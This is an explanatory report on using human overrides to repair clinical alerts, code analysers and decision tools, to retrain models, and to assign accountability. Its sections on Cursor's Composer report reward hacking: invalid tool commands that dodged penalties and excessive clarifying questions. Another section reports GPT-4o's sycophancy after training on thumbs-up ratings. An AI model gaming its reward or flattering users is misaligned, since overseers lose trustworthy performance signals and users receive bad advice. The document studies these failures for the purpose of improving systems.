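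Alerts fell by 71,227 a week. McCoy and colleagues report this as a 15.43% reduction, which is the sum of the percentages for the two rounds. Dividing by the original weekly total gives 14.6%. More than half of the reduction, 40,813 alerts a week, came from turning off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness. The volunteer who reviewed it was a primary care physician who was not certified to build alerts. Informatics staff could make the change, so knowing that the alert was useless was evidently more valuable here than knowing how to program one.

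The programme's leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and volunteers each spent between two and more than 20 hours. This was a one-off review, but an alert can become unsuitable years after launch. At Mayo, people who proposed a new alert had to report on it once, within a few months. After that, it was unclear who in clinical practice was responsible for improving it. The governing subcommittee has since added ongoing monitoring with dashboards and reports. Al Wahsh and colleagues also call for each alert to have an operational owner after launch, and for "champions" from clinical practice. An owner in infection control would probably have known that the masking policy was about to change.

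Google gives the people who build its automated code checks a stronger reason to respond. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe a platform that runs these checks, called analysers, on proposed changes to the company's software. Engineers write the rules, and the warnings appear while a colleague is reviewing the code. The reviewer can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the code's author can apply a suggested repair. The platform's team calculates a rate for each analyser:

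not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

An analyser that reaches 10% goes on probation, and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, the team may switch it off immediately, although in practice it usually worked with the author to fix it. A later account, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describes a stricter rule, under which the team disables an analyser above 10% until its authors improve it. Permanent removal is rare. Each "Not useful" click also automatically files a bug report with the team that owns the analyser.

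In 2014, the complaint rate for an analyser that checked code documentation had fallen below 10% when a new bug made it jump in week 24. The analyser's author used click logs and reports to trace the bug, and released a fix in week 33. Nine weeks is a long time to leave a bad warning in place, but without the clicks the author might not have known about it.

The not-useful rate leaves out developers who ignore a warning without clicking anything. Sadowski and colleagues consider it a good measure of annoyance but an imperfect measure of quality. Google also learned that giving people an easy way to avoid bad warnings can hide faults. In a later book chapter, it reports that developers could once suppress warnings from particular analysers, and that complaints began as soon as it removed this option. The complaints revealed real faults, including a checker for one programming language that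 was running on files written in another. Developers had each been suppressing the bad warnings instead of reporting them, much as reviewers in the benefits office correct a payment and move on.

Hospitals should be wary of copying Google's automatic switch-off. A limit of 10% or 25% would have removed the kidney-related drug alerts that Nanji and colleagues studied, even though those alerts were usually worth following. Google can do without a warning for a few weeks because tests and human reviewers may still catch the error, and because it can easily release a corrected version of most of its software. Where a missed warning could injure someone, a high override rate should start a review with a named person responsible and a deadline, and the alert should stay on unless the review finds a reason to remove it.

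### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedy has to follow from what the investigation finds.

| What the investigation finds | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks a fact or misreads it | Correct the data or the rule | Text in the potassium field |
| The output is right but people misunderstand it | Rewrite the message | A sepsis alert that did not explain itself |
| Many outputs are too weak to be worth acting on | Move the threshold | A risk alert that fires at a very low probability |
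| The output comes too early or reaches the wrong person | Change the timing or recipient | Mayo's isolation alert |
| The output is right and reviewers misjudge it | Train staff | Sound kidney alerts that doctors dismiss |
| An organisational rule creates the conflict | Change the policy, or the system's version of it | Discharge alerts that exist for compliance |
| Nobody needs the output | Retire it | Vanderbilt's chronic-illness alert |

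Checking the data first makes sense because several other remedies can hide a data fault. Suppose the benefits office responded to its 1,000 monthly overrides by sending reviewers only the recommendations above 700 euros. Overrides would fall, but a claimant who should receive 450 euros would get the mistaken 600 without any review.

Data faults can often be fixed with a small change that has a large effect. In another case from *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, an alert warned that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. A clinician commented that the patient had already received one. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often. Aaron and colleagues describe the same omission in a different alert, so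 anyone who repairs a list should also check other rules that use the same list or a similar one.

Some outputs are correct but badly explained. Google's engineers wrote a check for a text-formatting function that accepts only one kind of placeholder. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong, and every time the developer had used a different placeholder. The check was right, so retuning it would have been a mistake. The reports stopped after the team changed the warning to state which placeholder the function accepts.

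Unlike correcting a fault, moving a threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. Suppose an alert fires for 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom are at risk, and clinicians override the other 900. A higher threshold reduces the alerts to 500, of which 80 are for patients at risk. Overrides fall from 900 to 420, but 20 at-risk patients no longer trigger an alert, or one for every 24 false alarms avoided.

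Whether that is a good exchange depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that a patient is at risk, *B* the benefit of a warning when the risk is real, and *C* the cost of interrupting someone, the alert is worth showing when:

p × B > C

If a justified warning does 50 times as much good as an interruption does harm, the alert should fire whenever the chance that it is justified exceeds 2%, and clinicians may rightly override most of the alerts they see. If fatigue makes people miss other warnings, the harm from an interruption is greater than the few seconds lost closing a window. Clinicians seem to accept this reasoning. In interviews reported in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one said of more serious dangers that "having false positives is tolerable".

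When an alert's content is right, changing who receives it can be enough. Mayo's team recommended sending the isolation alert only to infection-control administrators, as a silent entry that would not interrupt them. Training the nurses instead would have been a worse solution, because they objected to being given the task and the alert's designers had not originally intended it for them.

Training reviewers is the right remedy only when an audit shows that the outputs were sound and the reviewers were wrong to override them, though managers may find it attractive because it leaves the software unchanged. The kidney alerts nearly meet that test, but the hospital should first check whether the message gave doctors enough information to judge the dose.

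The people who maintain the alerts usually don't have the authority to change policy. Around half of Mayo's interruptions came from alerts related to regulation or compliance. The software team can make such an alert less disruptive, but someone in compliance has to decide whether the requirement calls for an interruption.

An alert can be retired at one site and kept at others. One hospital group had an alert asking clinicians to assign each inpatient to a primary team. After a user at a small community hospital complained, the alert's maintainers learned that this hospital didn't use such teams, so the alert fired for every patient. With the agreement of the hospital's leaders, they turned it off only there.

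### Checking that errors fell as well as overrides

Overrides fall when a rule improves, but also when it stops working. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that malfunctions are common and often last a long time, and that alerts which fail to fire are particularly hard to detect. Users can't comment on an alert that never appears. The causes of malfunctions include software upgrades, changed codes and accidental edits to rules, so a repair can stop an alert that patients need.

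Some remedies automatically reduce overrides. For example, if Mayo stops showing the isolation alert to nurses, their overrides will fall to zero whether or not infection control improves. A useful test would compare the share of infected patients under the right precautions before and after the redesign. Al Wahsh and colleagues report neither that comparison nor the alert's later override rate, so their study is better evidence of what was wrong with the alert than of whether the redesign fixed it.

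A good repair can also leave the number of alerts unchanged. One rule at Partners prompted doctors to check the blood level of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, even in patients who were using it as eye drops and didn't need the test. The team excluded eye drops from the rule but saw no significant drop in how often it fired. Clinicians had complained that they could not see why the sepsis alert was firing, so the hospital added each patient's risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results to the message. The alert fired as often as before, and clinicians said it was better, but nobody reported whether they treated sepsis sooner.

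Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020) offer a better model for evaluation in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*. They studied an alert for 19 weeks before and 19 weeks after its redesign, and measured alert fatigue, influence on behaviour and task completion separately. Separate measures let a hospital tell whether an alert has become less tiresome because it works better or because people have stopped noticing it.

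A before-and-after comparison also needs to allow for other changes. Clickbusters began in March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting hospital care and would have changed the number of alerts anyway. McCoy and colleagues used unmodified alerts as a comparison. If those fired 20% less often after a round, the researchers credited the programme with 80% of the fall in modified alerts.

This correction works for alerts that the programme switched off. If an alert had fired 1,000 times a week and would have fallen to 800 without any intervention, switching it off removed 800. But the method overstates the effect of changes to alerts that stayed on. Suppose a modified alert fell from 1,000 to 800, just as unmodified alerts did. The modification had no effect, yet the method counts 160 fewer alerts as its result. A better method would subtract the actual number from the 800 expected without the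 change. The overall result is probably still close to correct, because one switched-off alert accounts for more than half of the reported reduction.

The benefits office can measure errors directly by auditing payments, but a random sample of all claims would be a weak test of the new income field. The 100 overpayments a month that got past reviewers were only 1% of all payments. If the new field had fixed nothing, a random sample of 200 would still contain only about two of these errors, and there is a 13% chance that it would contain none.

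The office should therefore sample the claims that the fault could affect. If 1,000 claims a month include a scanned payslip, and all 400 of the model's missing-income errors are in those claims, 10% of those claimants were receiving the wrong amount after review. A sample of 200 would have contained about 20 errors before the repair and should contain almost none afterwards. The auditor should record underpayments as well as overpayments, because a faulty link between the two databases could give a claimant somebody else's income.

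It would be safer to try the repair on a random half of new claims for the first month. Both halves would have the same reviewers, season and mix of claimants, and the office could go back to the old version if the audit found new errors. McCoy and colleagues suggest piloting a changed alert with a small group of users and watching for unexpected effects. They also recommend making only one or a few changes at a time, which makes it easier to tell which change caused a new problem.

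## How are overrides used to retrain a model, and what can go wrong?

When someone repairs a rule-based alert, they write the new condition and can read it before it goes live. To retrain a model, people supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples better. Nobody writes the change, so the system owner has to test the new version to find out what it does differently.

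### Labels, preferences and rewards

An override can enter training as a corrected label, a preference or a reward.

A *corrected label* is the right answer for a case. When a reviewer in the benefits office lowers a recommended payment from 600 euros to 450, the label is 450, and training moves the model's recommendations for similar claims towards that figure. Corrections made because income was missing from the data are good labels only after the office has added the income field.

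The office also needs labels for the claims that nobody overrode. It could simply treat every final payment as correct, but each error that reviewers missed would then become a training example. If the next model copies the final payments perfectly, its error rate before review will equal the old system's final error, the share of payments still wrong after review.

In System B, where reviewers override 21.7% of wrong outputs (d) and 5% of correct ones (f), the model's error rate falls from 30% to 27% after one round of retraining and to 25% after two. The rate eventually settles at f ÷ (d + f), which is about 19% for System B and about 1% for System A. A real model's error rate may be somewhat lower if reviewers' mistakes are random, because training averages over many similar cases, but a mistake that most reviewers share will not average out. System B's office would do better to pay for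 audited labels than to keep retraining on its own decisions.

GitHub found that labelled examples could teach its code-editing model what a good suggestion looks like, but could not explicitly teach it what makes a suggestion bad.

A *preference pair* includes both. It records that the reviewer preferred the replacement to the model's output, which suits drafted letters and other tasks with many acceptable answers. The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every possible output a score, *R*. If *r* is the model's output and *a′* is the reviewer's replacement, then:

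P(reviewer prefers a′ to r) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[R(a′) − R(r)]))

The higher the replacement scores relative to the output, the more likely the reviewer is to prefer the replacement. The number β sets how closely choices follow the scores. With β at 1, the reviewer has a 50% chance of preferring the replacement if the two score equally, 73% if it scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training finds scores that make the reviewers' actual choices likely. The result is a *reward model*, which developers then use to train the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

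A pair shows only which letter the reviewer preferred, so both may state the wrong payment. If the office records a rejection without the replacement letter, the pair is incomplete.

A *reward* is a number assigned to the reviewer's action, such as plus one for accepting an output and minus one for rejecting it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces varied outputs, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. Rewards are easy to collect because the reviewer doesn't have to write a replacement output, but someone has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source setup in which the software reports a rejection if a programmer does not accept a suggestion within ten seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to read a suggestion carefully could therefore train the model against it.

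### From a pile of overrides to a new version

The owner first removes overrides that contain no information about the quality of the recommendation. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five categories by cause. They give no weight in training to overrides caused by lack of time or staff, and full weight to those caused by genuine clinical disagreement.

Next, someone has to *adjudicate* the remaining overrides by deciding which ones are correct. In System B, about 35% of overrides replace a correct payment with a wrong one, so training on all of them would teach the model about one new error for every two it corrected. An auditor or a second reviewer can remove many of the wrong overrides.

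After training, the owner tests the new version on *held-out cases*, which were not used in training. Audits should supply the right answers for these cases, because a test based on reviewers' decisions would count the model as correct when it copied reviewers' mistakes. The cases should also be more recent than the training data, since the office wants to know how the model will do next month.

The overall error rate is not enough to judge a retrained model. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 held-out claims wrong, and the new one fixes 60 of those but gets 30 others wrong for the first time. The error rate falls from 10% to 7%, but the 30 new errors may all affect one group of claimants. Reviewers may miss them because the old version was reliable on those claims.

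If the results are good, the owner can *stage the rollout*. The new version might first run alongside the old one with its outputs hidden, then handle a small random share of claims, then all of them. The owner keeps the old version ready for a *rollback* and decides beforehand which results would trigger one and who may order it. The law also limits changes to some systems after deployment.

How quickly an organisation can repeat this depends on how soon it learns whether an output was good. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the reward model monthly, because patients' outcomes take 30 to 90 days to arrive. A code editor, by contrast, gets a reaction to its output within seconds.

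### Cursor's training on accepted and rejected code

In the code editor Cursor, a generative model called Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains this model on users' reactions, using a system that handles over 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, then:

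expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether further suggestions are possible elsewhere in the code.

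This method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, because reactions to an earlier version don't show how to improve the current one. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions, trains on them and releases again, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. Ordinary users were therefore supplying the training data and testing the product at the same time.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that the share programmers accepted rose by 28% in relative terms. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 253. They would receive almost the same number of useful suggestions, but unwanted ones would fall from 750 to about 537. This is a benefit if interruptions disrupt their work.

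The developer reported these results itself, without giving the underlying acceptance rates or any measure of whether the accepted code was correct. A programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also trains for the number of characters that users accept and keep, and says this number rose by 20%.

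Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs the new version through test suites to look for significant regressions. In comparisons run on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The share of edits kept is a better measure than a click because it allows for users who change their minds. Both changes are small, though, and Cursor doesn't report how uncertain they are.

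The report describes *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the job better. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

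In another case, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Some questions are helpful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted hack works like a bug report. Their argument is convincing for faults that users can see, such as an assistant that keeps asking clarifying questions, but much less so for a security hole that nobody notices for a year. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, which suggests that an owner should track several measures that training does not reward.

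Longer tasks make rewards harder to interpret. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the small units of text that the model processes. A single reward for the whole attempt doesn't show which step deserved credit or blame. A reviewer's comment on the faulty step would be more informative than a rejection of the whole result.

### Weighting reviewers by capability

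Singh and colleagues argue that counting every reviewer's override equally can cause *suppression bias*, in which correct but difficult advice disappears because many reviewers cannot carry it out. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they doubt their own skill. A model that learns from the majority will stop recommending the drug, even though those clinicians needed support in using it.

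Their remedy is to use each reviewer's capability score, κ, which runs from 0 to 1, to weight that reviewer's decisions:

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

The constant β₀ gives even the least capable reviewers some influence, and β₁ sets how much more the capable ones have. The same β also appears in the Bradley–Terry formula, so capable reviewers' choices should follow the scores more closely.

Hypothetical override rates for doctors and nurse practitioners illustrate the effect of the weights. The numbers of recommendations and the weights in this table are also hypothetical.

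| | Experienced doctors | Mid-career nurse practitioners | Early-career nurse practitioners | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 140 | 160 | 400 |
| Overrides | 15 | 77 | 128 | 220 |
| **Override rate** | **15%** | **55%** | **80%** | **55%** |
| Weight per decision | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Weighted recommendations | 100 | 70 | 32 | 202 |
| Weighted overrides | 15 | 38.5 | 25.6 | 79.1 |
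| **Weighted override rate** | | | | **39%** |

Weighting the decisions turns a majority against the drug into a majority for it, so the model keeps recommending it. But the result depends on how steeply the weights fall. With weights of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the weighted override rate is 53%, and the majority is against the drug again. Singh and colleagues don't propose values for β₀ and β₁, and they say that other forms of the weighting need to be compared empirically.

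A deeper problem is that the formula never puts the chance of an override above 50% when the recommendation is better than the alternative, however inexperienced the reviewer. Lowering β makes a reviewer's choices more random, which moves that chance towards 50%. Yet early-career nurse practitioners override the drug 80% of the time. The formula can fit that rate only by scoring the alternative higher, which is the mistake the framework is meant to prevent. Weighting makes these misleading overrides count for less, but they still push the model towards scoring the alternative higher.

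One possible repair is to add a term, *h*, for how difficult the recommended action is for that reviewer:

P(override) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[R(a′) − R(r) + h]))

With β at 1 and the drug 1.7 points better than the alternative, difficulties of 0, 1.9 and 3.1 reproduce the rates of 15%, 55% and 80%. The model can then learn that the drug is good and that many people find it hard to start. This still assumes that experienced doctors find it easy to start, which the overrides alone cannot confirm. Singh and colleagues also plan to classify overrides by cause and give less weight to those caused by lack of skill, which would help to the extent that the classification is right.

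### The circularity problem

The framework uses the reward model's predictions to score reviewers, then uses those scores to update the reward model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and that the process could settle on any internally consistent answer, including one that reflects clinicians' shared bias.

For example, suppose each group's weight in the same 400 decisions equals the share of its decisions that the reward model predicts correctly. A reward model that starts out favouring the drug predicts acceptance every time, so it correctly predicts 85% of the experienced doctors' decisions, 45% of the mid-career group's and 20% of the early-career group's. The weighted override rate is then 41%, and the model continues to favour the drug.

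Now suppose the reward model initially scores the drug unfavorably and predicts an override every time. Its predictions match about 15%, 55% and 80% of the three groups' decisions. The least experienced group has the highest match, so the model rates it as the most capable. The weighted override rate rises to 67%, and the model continues to score the drug unfavorably. The same data can therefore lead to a favorable or an unfavorable score, depending on the model's initial score.

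Singh and colleagues would start with clinical guidelines and rough estimates of capability based on credentials and experience, which should favour the right answer. But they would also weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, and in this example the unweighted majority is against the drug.

Their main reply is that patients' outcomes provide an outside check on the process. Once the reward model stops changing, they would test it on held-out cases with known outcomes. If the actions it scores highest are associated with worse health, they would reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable.

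This avoids the circularity in principle, because a patient's admission to hospital does not depend on the reward model's rating of the doctor. But it works only if the team can tell what caused the outcome. If clinicians refer their sickest patients to a cardiologist, those patients will have worse outcomes even when the referral was right, and the test will unfairly favour the drug. Singh and colleagues accept this and say their approach needs methods for estimating cause and effect, which they name but do not develop. Those methods are less reliable when relevant differences between patients were not recorded, and outcomes may be missing when patients change insurer or receive care elsewhere. Repeated restarts would also weaken the test unless each attempt used new cases, because a model might eventually pass by luck.

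A randomised trial of support would be more convincing. The framework already provides for giving less experienced clinicians checks of the patient's laboratory values and a dosing schedule alongside the recommendation, and the company could give this help to a random half of them. If that half's override rate fell from 80% towards 15%, lack of skill or confidence would be a likely cause of the high rate. The help might also persuade clinicians to accept bad advice, so the trial should compare patients' health in the two groups.

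The argument for suppression bias is a sound warning, but the company behind the framework, Altitude, had published no validation by April 2026, so there is no evidence yet that the weighting prevents it. In the meantime, Singh and colleagues recommend weighting overrides by a rough measure such as experience or past performance, and watching whether the system's advice drifts towards simpler actions. Watching for drift seems safer because it doesn't require anyone to rate the staff.

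### Shared bias and advice that disappears

Capability weights can make a shared mistake worse. If the highest-rated clinicians all learned the same outdated habit, the model will adopt it faster than if everyone counted equally. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and recommend comparing the model with clinical guidelines, other sites and patients' outcomes. Weighting by seniority would also have failed to identify the better judges in the bail study.

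Clinicians may also share a habit of treating some groups of patients differently. If highly rated clinicians override a recommendation more often for patients from a minority group, the model could learn to treat those patients differently from others with the same medical needs. The framework doesn't yet include a safeguard against this. Before release, an owner could change only the patient's group in a set of test records and see whether the advice changes. This test can miss bias that comes through other fields, such as an address, that indicate the patient's group.

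Retraining can also remove the evidence that would correct the model. Suppose clinicians in one organisation have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. Retraining on their overrides makes the model recommend referral less often, and once it stops recommending referral, clinicians have no such advice to accept or override. Patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but their records don't show that the earlier model would have flagged them. The override rate is low and the model predicts clinicians' choices well, so the retraining appears successful by the usual measures.

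Cursor's reward has the same weakness in a less dangerous setting. When the model shows no suggestion, it gets a reward of zero and no reaction from the user. If it wrongly estimates that users would accept a type of suggestion only 20% of the time, it has no reason to show one and find out that the true figure is 60%. Reinforcement learning counters this by keeping some randomness in what the model tries.

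A hospital can't experiment so freely, but Singh and colleagues suggest periodically bringing back suppressed recommendations and testing them on held-out cases. They also advise monitoring what the system has stopped recommending. An owner could do this by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases and listing every kind of advice that the new version gives less often. If cardiology referrals fell from 80 to 10, a specialist could review the 70 missing referrals before any patient was affected.

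### Approval mistaken for quality

How much a model can learn from reviewers' acceptances depends on how well the reviewers check its outputs. In System A, reviewers accept 99% of correct outputs and 9% of wrong ones, so a correct output is 11 times as likely to be accepted. In System B, they accept 95% of correct outputs and about 78% of wrong ones, so a correct output is only 1.2 times as likely to be accepted. Rewarding System B's model for accepted outputs would therefore teach it very little about getting payments right. The owner could use known-answer tests to find out which reviewers' acceptances should count in retraining.

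Even attentive people may approve of an answer for the wrong reason. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a generative model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings enter training in much the same way as accepted or rejected suggestions, although they aren't overrides because the user doesn't replace the answer.

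OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up before finding out that the advice was bad.

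OpenAI took most of the steps a careful owner would take before releasing the update. It ran standard evaluations, safety tests, hands-on expert checks and a small user trial. The evaluations generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

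The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had helped train the model. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The experts' doubts were less precise, but they depended less on user ratings, so they deserved more weight than they got.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A rollout spread over two weeks might have exposed the problem while far fewer people were using the new version.

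OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early testing phase with volunteers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. A less drastic option is to use ratings mainly to find problems. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a person could investigate clusters of thumbs-down ratings without training the model to collect thumbs-up.

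### A detention tool changed to match its users

People can make the same mistake by hand. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a rule-based tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to recommend whether to detain or release migrants. The tool adds up points for factors such as criminal convictions and family ties, then rates each person's risk of endangering the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes the tool as it worked in 2012 and 2013, when it generally recommended release only if both risks were low. Supervisors could override its recommendations.

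ICE staff often overrode the recommendations of the agency's risk assessment tool, usually in favour of detention. In January 2014, ICE told its field offices that it was changing the tool, partly to reduce the number of overrides. Koulish and Calvo (2019) report in *The Human Factor* that the new version put more emphasis on criminal records, so fewer people counted as a low security risk. Evans and Koulish requested the evidence behind the risk factors and the later changes. After years of litigation, they had obtained the scoring rules but no documents showing where the tool's risk logic came from.

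Koulish and Calvo compared a version of the tool from 2012–2013 with one from 2015–2016, using records from a set of 1.4 million cases. Officers' objections to low-risk classifications fell from 32.6% to 20.3%, and those to high-risk classifications fell from 17.8% to 1.7%. (One of their chart captions swaps two of these figures.) Judged by the override rate, the tool had improved a great deal.

But the objection rate also changed while the tool stayed the same. In the year after the 2012 election, it fell from 30% to a little over 15% under a single version, perhaps because officers were getting used to it. Under another unchanged version, the rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

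When the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump in September 2016, the rate of objections to low-risk classifications rose to 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after, compared with an average of 26% over the surrounding weeks. One of the paper's regression tables gives a much lower average, 7.4%, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Migrants are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in two days, so a tool fitted to that week's overrides would have partly reflected the officers' politics.

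The officers may have been right about some cases, since nobody had shown that the original thresholds were sound either. Not every edit made the tool harsher. In February 2015, ICE stopped counting most minor traffic offences towards the public safety score. But the same revision replaced most of the factors for judging the risk of absconding with the government's enforcement priorities, such as how recently someone had entered the country. Those priorities don't measure whether a person will abscond.

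Later evidence shows that changing a tool's recommendations can also change staff decisions. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a 2017 edit after which the tool never recommended release. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release. Hausman doesn't attribute the edit to overrides, but his result means that if an agency changes a tool to match its staff's decisions, some of the agreement that follows may come from staff adapting to the tool.

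ICE could have tested the January 2014 change against outcomes before making it. Under the old scoring, ICE would already have released some people similar to those whom the new scoring moved from low to medium risk. It could have checked how many of them absconded or committed a serious offence. The check would have left out everyone whom supervisors had chosen to detain (the selective labels problem), but it would have given ICE some evidence about risk.

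## Who in an organisation answers for a system's overall performance?

When ICE changed its risk tool, partly to reduce overrides, a system owner should have had to show that the new scores predicted risk better than the old ones. At the Mayo Clinic, it was unclear who in clinical practice owned an alert once it had been running for a few months. Naming an owner is not enough, because the owner depends on the people who see individual cases, test the model and control the budget.

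### Six roles in the benefits office

The table applies six roles to the benefits office. These roles broadly follow 2011 advice from US bank supervisors, which separated owning a model from controlling its risks and from checking that everyone follows the rules.

| Role | What they can see | What they can change | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The recommendation, the papers and their own 25 or so overrides a month | The payment in one claim | Checking each claim with reasonable care and recording why they changed it |
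| Line manager | One team's workload, overrides and audit results | Workloads, training and who handles which claims | Giving reviewers the time and skill to check, and passing on repeated problems |
| System owner | Override records, audits and complaints from the whole office | The data the model receives, its settings and the claims it handles | Wrong payments across all claims, including those that reviewers miss |
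| Independent validator | The model's documentation, data and test results | Nothing in the model, but they can restrict its use | Whether the tests were sound and the findings reached someone who had to act |
| Internal audit | Records of how the other roles did their work | Nothing in the system, but they report to the board | Whether the whole arrangement works in practice |
| Accountable executive | Summaries from the owner, the validator and audit | Budgets, appointments and whether the office uses the model at all | Choosing a competent owner with enough authority, and the level of error the office accepts |

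In a small office, one person may hold several of these roles, but some combinations are risky. An owner who validates their own model has a reason to find it sound, and an auditor who helped to validate it would be reviewing their own work.

The owner should normally come from the department that uses the model. A head of claims, for example, can change the claim form, the reviewers' workload and the types of claim that go to the model, while the data team can change little besides the model. However, the head of claims benefits when the model processes claims quickly, so someone without that interest needs the power to restrict the model's use.

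### Who must act on the 300 errors, and by when

In the case of the missing income field, reviewers correct about 70 errors a week and let about 23 through. If they choose the right reason code, an analyst working for the owner can find the pattern after one week, when about 70 of 230 overrides involve the same empty field.

The owner's most urgent task is to limit the harm, which can be done before the fault is repaired. Within two working days, the owner could check twenty of the files, confirm the cause and stop using the model for claims that have a scanned payslip but no income figure. Reviewers would then process at most 1,000 extra claims a month by hand, or 25 each. If each claim takes ten minutes longer, every reviewer needs about four more hours a month, and the line managers have to find that time.

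A month seems a reasonable deadline for adding the field and linking the two databases, although a supplier might need longer. The validator then tests the repair on affected claims, and the restriction stays in place until the repair passes. If the repair isn't made within a month, the owner should have to explain the delay to the executive in writing. These deadlines are a matter of judgement, but the office can base them on the harm, since each week of delay means about 23 more overpayments.

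If the fault began six months ago, about 600 claimants have already received too much. The owner has to find them, and the executive should decide whether to ask for the money back, because that decision affects the budget and people who did nothing wrong.

The owner, the validator and the executive should each be able to suspend the model for all claims, and each needs a deputy. An unnecessary pause of one working day would leave reviewers with about 480 claims to process by hand or late, but that would probably do less harm than waiting for three people to agree during a serious fault. A reviewer shouldn't be able to switch off a model that 40 people use, but needs a same-day way to reach someone who can, for example if the model starts recommending zero for everyone.

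Internal audit has no part in the emergency, but months later auditors should be able to tell from the records when the overrides began, when the owner learned of them and when the restriction started. If six months passed before the owner knew, the owner has failed even if every reviewer did well.

### How US banks learned to analyse overrides

Banking has the most developed version of these roles. In April 2011, two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It concerned quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017 with technical changes.

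Under the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the model owner has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. Control staff manage independent validation and should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal audit checks that the owner and control staff do their jobs, without repeating their work. The board is ultimately responsible, although it generally delegates running the system to senior management.

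The supervisors' central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning criticism of a model by informed, objective people who can get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. In the benefits office, reviewers know the claims well but have little influence over the model, while an executive has that influence but may never have read a payslip. The office therefore needs a reliable way to get reviewers' knowledge to people with influence.

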